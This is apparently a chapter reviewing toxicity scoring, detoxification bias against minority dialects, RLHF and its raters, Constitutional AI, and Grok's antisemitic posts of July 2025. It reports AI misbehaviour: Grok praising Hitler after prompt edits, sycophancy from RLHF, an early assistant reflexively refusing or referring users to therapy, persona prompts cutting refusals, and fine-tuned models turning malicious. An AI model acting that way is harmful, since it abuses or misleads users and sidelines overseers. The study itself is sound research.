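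The false alarms were unevenly distributed. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the high-scoring texts contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the scores further would make the output less toxic to a human reader, and thought it might only worsen such side effects.

The raters were also an imperfect standard. Their agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers attributed part of the disagreement to the subject itself, since people differ over sarcasm and political anger, for example, and a clearer definition would not remove all of it. Disagreement among raters also weakens the preference data behind RLHF.

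### Text by and about minorities

A model's *loss* on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. When a model becomes much worse at predicting writing by or about some group, it is likely to be worse at writing about that group and at understanding what its members write.

The DeepMind model trained on unfiltered data predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but the model trained on filtered data had higher loss on the sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering increased the loss on those sentences the most. Filtering also increased loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. African-American English already made up only 0.07% of the documents in C4.

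The metric added to the apparent gap between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the filtered model's probability of toxicity was 0.22 after African-American English and 0.14 after White-Aligned English. Human raters who judged 100 samples for each dialect found no clear difference. A developer who saw only the metric's scores might filter harder.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, ran a more direct test on GPT-2 medium. They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English, equivalents of those tweets in African-American English, and tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens.

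Steering with PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. The researchers could vary the strength of a second method, GeDi, which mixes in the predictions of a smaller model. Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting in that test, it was close to 400 times as high. That ratio is extreme rather than typical, but the gap widened with strength for all the techniques whose perplexity they measured.

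Crowdworkers also found that every detoxified model produced less abuse than plain GPT-2, but that every one was more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. Speakers of the dialect would have had to write differently to get a sensible answer.

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labelled comments that all these techniques depend on. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English mistake it for rudeness. Because much real abuse targets minorities, the names of minority groups also appear more often in toxic comments than in others, so a classifier learns to treat those names as a sign of toxicity. Stronger detoxification then removes more of the harmless text that the classifier mistakes for abuse.

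A filter can also be heavily biased without raising the loss much. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss on a text of *n* tokens by no more than ln(1/ε)/*n* per token. A filter that discards 99 of every 100 passages about actresses could therefore raise the loss on a 100-token passage by at most ln(100)/100, or about 0.046, per token. The strictest training filter added far more, 0.17, even on the least toxic web documents. So although a large rise in loss is good evidence of bias, a small rise is little reason to think a filter is fair.

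These results are good evidence for the weak thesis, that technical measures are insufficient. Nobody could have found the lost coverage from the toxicity score alone; it took human raters and a deliberate choice of dialects. The results are weaker evidence for the strong thesis, because raters who know the dialect would improve the labels, and better labels would make a better filter, which is still a technical measure. Welbl and colleagues say that the trade-off need not be permanent.

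### Later models

The percentages above come from GPT-2 medium and DeepMind's 1.4-billion-parameter model, which were base models and small even in 2021. The drawbacks measured in them may not carry over to a chatbot that has been through years of further development. The weakness in the labels, however, comes from the data and the raters, so it does not depend on the size of the model.

Language models fine-tuned to follow instructions rarely produce toxic text from non-toxic prompts, but they still often do so from toxic ones. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuned models with their base versions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning reduced the probability of toxicity from 20.3% to 2.6% on non-toxic prompts and from 98.8% to 62.8% on toxic prompts. For Mistral 7B, the probability fell from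 21.7% to 4.7% on non-toxic prompts and from 99.5% to 79.3% on toxic prompts.

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found much the same with ToxiGen, a test set of statements about minority groups that includes both subtle hostility and open insults. Four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of the prompts, which the researchers chose as a stress test.

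Later training can undo some of the improvement. Many developers now turn a chat model into a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared such models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, using 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring only the final answers. Toxicity as measured by Perspective was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models. It rose to 41.9% after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and to 31.4% after reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning. A system prompt forbidding toxic content did little for the first group, which still reached 40.9%. (System prompts can work in the other direction as well, as Grok's antisemitic posts showed in July 2025.)

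These models became ruder unintentionally. Their training rewarded correct answers and gave little or no weight to anything else, and their developers mostly checked mathematics. The remedy is a routine technical step, measuring toxicity again after each stage of training. Kini and colleagues found no toxicity results in the reports on several models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Reports on the largest commercial models now mostly cover toxicity under other subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on harmful requests, child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and political bias, but none on toxicity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's replies comply with OpenAI's safety policies in difficult conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI introduced these tests because models had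 come close to the maximum score on its older ones.

The newer tests are better suited to someone in crisis. OpenAI's include conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger, which a score for a single text would miss. But OpenAI now grades its model against its own rules, while Jigsaw's definition at least came from outside the company.

### Should developers filter toxic training data?

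Many developers filter abuse out of training data as a precaution. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this practice. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on the same amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, and then tried to detoxify each version.

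In their explanation, a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activations. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The researchers define the *entanglement* of a concept as its largest overlap with any other, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same line). When toxicity is highly entangled, pushing the model away from it also pushes the model away from something harmless. In a toy model, a pattern that was rare in the training data became less entangled as they added more examples of it. A model trained on more abusive text might therefore represent toxicity more separately, so a developer could suppress it with less effect on harmless concepts.

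The results on ToxiGen fit this account. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100, and lower is better:

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a relative of RLHF, trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The model with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering achieved this with almost no extra damage to general prediction. The bottom row overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged its general predictions more than the clean model's. Beyond 10% 4chan text, the benefit of adding it to a steered model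 began to shrink.

Li and colleagues call their answer to the filtering question definitive, which is too strong a claim for models of this size. They measured entanglement only in the toy model. Their evidence for it in OLMo is indirect, because they showed only that simple classifiers applied to the model's activations recognised toxic text slightly better after OLMo was trained on 4chan. The experiment also covers abuse, not dangerous information. A model may need to know what an insult is to avoid using one, but this does not mean it needs instructions for self-harm.

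Even so, the result makes strict filtering look like a poor default for a developer who controls everything from pretraining to deployment. This may not hold for a developer who publishes a base model for anyone to download, because some users will skip the later treatment and get the results in the row marked "None". Developers could therefore reasonably make opposite choices about the same model's training data, depending on who will use it and how.

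### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw said it was closing Perspective on 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone tool had fallen and its own mission had changed. It offers users no direct help in moving to another tool. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 had used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data.

Dependence on the tool had caused problems well before the closure. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reported that Jigsaw appeared to have updated the underlying model without formally telling users. When the researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set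 of benchmarks, so a model could have gained or lost places without being changed.

Updating such a tool can be reasonable, since slurs and coded language change, but Hartmann and colleagues object that nobody outside Jigsaw could choose a version, see what had changed or find out why scores differed between groups. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Another team found that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Outsiders could measure such gaps but could not trace them to particular raters, instructions or comments, which Jigsaw had not documented well enough.

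Hartmann and colleagues mainly argue that the field's use of Perspective was circular. Its scores were used to filter training data, label examples for new classifiers, and then evaluate the resulting models and classifiers. A model that had inherited Perspective's mistakes would do well on a test that contained the same mistakes. They write that the field had, in effect, narrowed its definition of toxicity to one system's threshold.

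Hartmann and colleagues go a little far in calling the errors invisible. Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found and published them in 2021, using human raters and text in other dialects. It is more troubling that researchers kept using Perspective for years afterwards. It was free and fast, and everyone else's results used it, so a team that switched to something better could not have compared its model with other people's. Hartmann and colleagues also admit that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that competitors nobody can inspect may be worse.

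The most likely replacements for Perspective are language models that act as judges. *TriEval* (2026) uses one to avoid depending on a service that may change. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models that classify text against a policy the user supplies. Anyone can download and keep a copy of such a model, which solves the problem of silent updates. A written policy can also account for context that Perspective ignored. But teams with different policies will measure toxicity differently, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers track versions of their prompts no better than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

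They want the research community to own its instruments instead. Their ten requirements include fixed and citable versions, published details of who the raters were, a definition developed with the groups most affected by abuse, and funding from several institutions so that the service can continue if one leaves. They don't expect those groups to agree, and ask that the instrument record the disagreement rather than average it away. They have not built such an instrument or estimated its cost.

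Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, set a precedent for handing over a company's evaluation tool when it moved from Meta to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and rating guidelines. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers will be able to look up those scores, but the archive won't show how Perspective would have scored any other text.

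## Training on human preferences and whose judgement of harm counts

Perspective's raters judged comments that people had left on websites. In RLHF, raters compare the model's own answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters chose. The raters' judgement of harm directly shapes the model's output, so it matters who they are and what the developer asked them to look for.

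Most developers use some version of three criteria from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an assistant aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the user's task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information and is correct about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

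The researchers chose these words because they were simple and memorable, but knew they were imprecise. They wrote that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and depends on who is using the assistant, when and where. They concluded that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for how it defines alignment.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in three steps:

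1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer. A second network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give every answer a number, its reward.
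3. For about 31,000 prompts, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the resulting model the tuned policy.

In step 2, training minimises this loss for each pair:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.05 if the chosen answer's reward is 3 higher than the other's, and rises to 3.05 if it is 3 lower. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. The rewards therefore have no natural zero that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

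In step 3, training maximises the average of

r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the tuned model gives the answer and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without it, the model could wander into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. (The full InstructGPT objective has a third term, which keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.)

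Suppose a user writes that the week has been unbearable. Answer A asks whether they are having thoughts of suicide, answer B acknowledges the feeling and invites them to say more, and 70% of raters prefer A. The average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.7, so the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The objective is highest when the odds of A against B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the tuned odds are e^8.47, or about 4,800 to 1. Although 30% of raters preferred B, the tuned model gives it about once for every 4,800 times it gives A.

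The share of A among the tuned model's answers depends heavily on β:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | almost 100% |

Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. The table gives the end point of training, but developers usually stop before then. The example also assumes that many people rate the same pair, whereas most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, so the reward model has to infer something like a 70/30 split from similar pairs.

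Whether losing B is bad depends on why the 30% chose it. If they were tired or had misread the message, the model is better without their votes. If they had been suicidal themselves and knew how the question can sound from a stranger, training has discarded the most useful opinions in the sample. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases because it gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is rating or asking.

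Raising β to 1 would not solve this, because the model would then give B to 30% of users at random, regardless of which users need it.

Bias in the starting model can also override raters' judgements. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines a starting model that favours one of two answers by 99 to 1. If β is 1 and 70% of raters prefer the rare answer, the tuned model will still give the common one about 98% of the time, because patterns learned from web text outweigh the majority's preference. The paper calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

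### Less toxic when asked

InstructGPT's results on toxicity were mixed. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both models were instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction, the difference disappeared. Human ratings of outputs for 1,729 prompts showed the same pattern. When both models were instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

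So the training had mainly made the model better at following instructions, which is what the contractors had rewarded. When the contractors produced training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations the researchers reversed this order, so they tested the model on priorities they had not trained it on. The version trained only on the contractors' written answers was the least toxic, but raters liked it least, possibly because its output was short or broken.

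Ouyang and colleagues also had difficulty judging harm because, as Weidinger and others describe, it depends on the setting. They first asked contractors whether each output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because answering required too much guesswork about how somebody would use the text. They asked narrower yes-or-no questions instead, including whether the output encouraged violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Such outputs were too rare in their data to show a significant difference between the models.

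Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained for harmlessness directly. Crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with Anthropic's models. In one, they asked for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into, for instance, using toxic language or planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the rejected one. The first main batch of data had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

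The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. Larger reward models trained on both were less affected by this conflict. Crowdworkers found it much harder to get harmful replies from the assistant trained on both than from the one trained only to be helpful.

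An earlier version recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought this happened because a reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and gets nearly the top score for harmlessness. Crowdworkers had always picked the *worse* reply, so the data contained many replies to avoid but hardly any skilful responses to dangerous messages. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", who stays in the conversation and tries to talk the person round. They partly fixed the problem by training on more of the helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

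This failure came from one decision about how to collect comparisons. The algorithm would have worked just as well with the opposite instruction. Someone who has trained crisis line volunteers could probably have warned the researchers that a list of things not to say is a poor way to teach the job.

### Who the raters were

The "human preferences" used to train language models can come from a small group of people, and people often disagree about which output is better. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of Anthropic's comparisons. They agreed with the company's researchers on about 63% of a sample, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

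OpenAI's higher figure is partly due to how it hired. The company tested whether applicants agreed with its researchers on which text to flag as sensitive, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, and whether they ranked answers in the same order. Applicants who disagreed with the researchers about what was sensitive were therefore less likely to be hired. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

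Some evidence suggests that the contractors' preferences were not unique to them. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But all five groups worked for the same company under the same instructions, so the test provides little evidence about other people's preferences.

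In a section on whom the model is aligned to, the paper acknowledges that researchers and customers shaped the model as well as the contractors. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and a customer might want to maximise the time people spend on a platform, which those people may not want. Most of the people the model would affect had no part in the process. Ziems and colleagues similarly observe that in data work generally, annotators supply the judgements, but a project manager or client often decides which values come first.

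### The method and the companies that use it

This makes RLHF an obvious target for the socio-technical argument. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, called it "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. The journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), changes this to "deeply insufficient" and adds that RLHF may be counterproductive if developers treat it as a complete solution. The critics accept that RLHF has improved language models, but they deny that it can make a system act in accordance with human values (value alignment), because someone has to decide whose values to use and how to express them.

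Some of their objections apply to RLHF itself, and others to how companies have used it. A company can change its practices without giving up the method.

The complaint about vague criteria concerns how developers use RLHF, since the method works with any instructions. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the critics fairly contrast this with the warning by Askell and colleagues that deployers must answer for the definition. But OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for its contractors. The critics' complaint about secrecy also concerns developers' choices. Companies rarely say who rated their models or what the raters were told, but RLHF doesn't prevent them from publishing this, and OpenAI did so for InstructGPT.

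Employers also determine data workers' pay and status. According to Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, these workers have an incentive to submit the ratings they think a largely American or Western employer wants, whatever they believe themselves. Recruiting from more countries may therefore add less variety than it seems. That should concern a company that claims to have collected the values of humanity, though it might not matter to one that wants raters to apply a written rule consistently.

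The critics also object to having raters choose the "less harmful" of two replies, since both may be harmful. They read this as tolerance for harm, which seems a little unfair to the people who designed the comparisons, but the method does have a real problem. The loss used to train the reward model depends only on the gap between the two replies' rewards. If a rater compares two bad replies to a suicidal user, the reward model learns that one is better but gets no signal that neither should ever appear. A developer can add that signal by having people write good replies or rate each reply on an absolute scale, as Google did for LaMDA, an early chatbot.

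Sycophancy is also partly a result of RLHF. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, training a model to maximise their approval will make it more agreeable. Users' own ratings can have the same effect, as they later did with ChatGPT. The critics link this to reported cases in which chatbots encouraged users towards suicide, but concede that it is hard to say how much RLHF contributed to any one of them.

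They also object that raters judge replies out of context, long before any consequences appear. This is true of ordinary RLHF, but the paper cites a partial remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see the simulated outcome of a conversation before they rate it. The remedy depends on how accurate the simulation is, and nobody knows how to simulate, for example, the effect of weeks of sympathetic nightly replies on a widower.

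The objection best supported by the mathematics is that there is no single set of human values to align to. Standard RLHF has one reward function, so it has to merge its raters' differing preferences into one, and a small β then makes the model strongly favour the outputs that this function scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues agree that no training process can satisfy everyone at once, and suggest models that developers could condition on the preferences of different groups. That would keep the minority's judgement, but someone would have to decide which groups to recognise and whose preferences apply in a given conversation, a decision that a 15-year-old, a parent and a psychiatrist might each claim the right to make.

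The critics, Dobbe among them, want designers to work on institutions and procedures together with the technology, and they prefer smaller, limited-purpose models. Much of this may be wise, but it does not follow from the faults of RLHF. A small model for a clinic could also have a badly chosen reward, and a general-purpose model trained by another method would still have users its developers had not imagined. The paper makes a good case for the weak thesis, but the strong thesis requires comparing RLHF with the institutional measures the paper recommends, and the paper does not do this.

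### Asking more people

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) measures the disagreement between raters that a single reward function can hide. It uses conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. One part has 990 conversations, each judged by about 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, all judged by the same 123 American raters.

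Using this many raters is expensive, but it lets researchers study disagreement. If 70% of 123 raters call a reply safe, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and researchers can check whether the other 30% are spread across groups or come mostly from one. With a single rater per reply, as in most of the InstructGPT data, they cannot tell a careless click from a considered objection.

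For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. Because each score is linked to a profile, researchers can recalculate the results for different populations, and the ranking of the models changed depending on whose scores were included. A company that picks its model by average approval is therefore also choosing, perhaps unintentionally, whose preferences count.

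The measurements in DICES and PRISM show that a different panel would have chosen differently, but neither project set out to deploy a chatbot trained on the wider panel's choices.

One project trained a model on public input, using a method that replaces many of the human raters with written rules. Anthropic introduced this method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model drafts a reply to a provocative message, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it. Developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices replace human choices in training the reward model for harmlessness. In one of the original prompts, the model had to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

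Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that these virtues can conflict and that politeness is a poor guide to harm. They have a point about self-harm, since a polite reply can still agree that a life is hopeless. But a written principle has an advantage over a crowdworker's intuition because outsiders can read it and argue with it.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that looks for statements with support across groups of differing opinion. The researchers removed duplicates, merged similar statements and reworded the popular ones as principles for a public constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's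 own constitution. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The team then trained one model on the public constitution and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias on BBQ, a test of stereotypes, in all nine social categories. The two did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and people who talked to both found them similarly helpful and harmless.

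So broader input can change what a model does, at least somewhat. It is harder to say how much of the change came from the public, because the two constitutions also differed in wording and the researchers made many of the decisions between a participant's vote and a training example. Choosing statements that most groups can accept can also leave out the concerns of minorities. A rule that matters enormously to people who have attempted suicide, but to hardly anyone else, may never get enough votes to become a principle.

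### Who writes the rules now

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both cover self-harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, the model should respond with empathy, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources where relevant. It should not change the subject or withdraw from the conversation. This last rule addresses a failure that Bai and colleagues found in 2022: flatly refusing was the model's safest way to get a high score.

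Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. It relies more on judgement than on fixed rules, but it sets some limits on what a business that uses Claude can switch off. Claude should point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business's instructions. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. This is more careful than recommending therapy to everyone, which leads to unwanted referrals, but it depends on Claude recognising the signs of risk.

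Employees of the two companies wrote these documents. Amanda Askell, the main writer of Anthropic's, also led the 2021 paper that proposed "helpful, honest and harmless". Both companies have consulted outsiders. Clinicians have advised OpenAI on replies to people in crisis, though the clinicians often disagree about which reply is good. In 2025 OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to judge model replies and compared their judgements with the Model Spec. It accepted some of the changes that the comparison suggested and postponed or rejected others.

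Publishing the rules answers part of the criticism of RLHF. A bereaved parent or a psychiatrist can now look up a rule and say what is wrong with it, which nobody could do with the intuitions of 20 crowdworkers. But neither has the power to change the rule. In the terms of the socio-technical argument, the companies have made their choice of values visible without giving up control over it.

A better rule also does not guarantee better replies, because someone still has to turn it into training examples and grades, and the model has to apply it to messages that may only hint at danger. *Collective Constitutional AI* tested the trained model's replies for bias. An equivalent experiment for self-harm would be fairly simple. Researchers would train the same model twice, once on preferences from the usual raters and once on preferences from people who have been suicidal. Clinicians and people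 who have been suicidal would then compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the replies hardly differed, wider participation would have made the rules more legitimate without making the chatbot safer.

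## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X, the social network that xAI owns. In a Fortune (2025) article about Grok published the same day, Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI said that editing the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly.

### Sixteen hours on X

Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post, and the bot replies publicly in the same thread. Musk had complained for weeks that its answers parroted established media, and announced on 4 July that xAI had improved it significantly. Over that weekend the company added two lines to Grok's published system prompt, instructing it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

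*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes Grok's posts of 8 July. A troll account with a Jewish surname had mocked children who died in a flood in Texas. Grok's replies linked such surnames to hatred of white people, named Hitler as the best person to deal with it, and described the Holocaust as an effective response. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". According to a letter from members of Congress, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

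xAI switched the bot off on X that afternoon and deleted some of the posts. Late on 11 July it apologised and named a cause, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares the bot's input had begun adding a set of outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, which fits the time xAI gave for the shutdown, 3:13 p.m. on 8 July.

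xAI's engineers looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another asked it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last asked for an engaging, human-sounding reply that did not repeat what the post already said.

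### How a reply turned abusive

Grok works from a text that combines the system prompt, posts from the thread and the user's question. Suppose a thread contains a news item and two antisemitic comments, and another user tags @grok to ask who is to blame. Ordinary instructions would lead Grok to treat the comments as material to discuss, but the outdated ones also lead it to match their tone, which an objection or a refusal would break. Grok then posts its answer in the thread, where it may become another hostile post for the next answer to match. xAI described much the same effect in its statement, saying that the instructions reinforced hate speech already in a thread and put engaging replies ahead of the bot's "core values".

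On 9 July, Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". This is only part of the explanation, because xAI had also instructed Grok to follow users' tone. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

The trained model was the same throughout. xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the language model and that no other service using its models had the problem. A *New York Times* test, summarised by The Decoder, gives some idea of how much a prompt alone can change a model's answers. By 11 July, xAI's prompt edits had pushed Grok's answers further to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

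xAI's account may be incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison notes that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of Grok's published prompts. This is compatible with xAI's account, in which the line came from old code, but it means that people who read the published prompt were not reading everything Grok received. Daily Dot also reports strange posts from as early as 5 July, two days before the update. Users found these after the story broke, so they may be ordinary errors, or they may have another cause, such as training.

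xAI deleted the published line about political incorrectness but kept the one about media bias, eWeek reported. It then left the deleted line off its list of the instructions it blamed for the posts. By the middle of July the line was back, in the prompt of the new Grok 4 model, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. Presumably xAI had concluded that the line was harmless. But the published instructions and the ones xAI blamed were both in force on 8 July, and outsiders cannot tell from the posts how much each set contributed.

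### Personas and toxicity

Researchers had known for two years that a persona in the system prompt can make a polite model abusive. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) gave ChatGPT 90 personas by instructing it to speak exactly like a given person. In these personas, ChatGPT wrote about 123 subjects, including genders and races, and completed phrases from RealToxicityPrompts. Its output was up to six times as toxic as without a persona, and the toxicity varied greatly between personas.

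Later models still have this weakness, to very different degrees. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested three models, each with 3,400 direct requests for hateful text and 3,400 that included a persona. With the persona, refusals fell from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. (The study detected refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed some worded differently.) These differences qualify xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model. The faulty instructions were, but a more resistant model might have done less damage.

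*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) offers a possible explanation based on a model's internal workings. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, and it began to give malicious answers on other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version suggested robbing a bank.

To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that split the model's internal activations into 2.1 million separate features. They picked features that had become more active after the fine-tuning, then added or subtracted each one while a model was answering. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on web text where morally questionable characters speak. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and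 subtracting it made the fine-tuned versions much less malicious.

The same feature is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. So a few sentences in a prompt can apparently activate part of what the bad fine-tuning strengthened.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. When the researchers added one such feature to Google's Gemma 3 27B, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful data. The fine-tuning also weakened features connected with refusal, empathy and crisis response. A chatbot with a hostile persona might therefore be both ruder and worse at helping a suicidal user, though the researchers did not test this.

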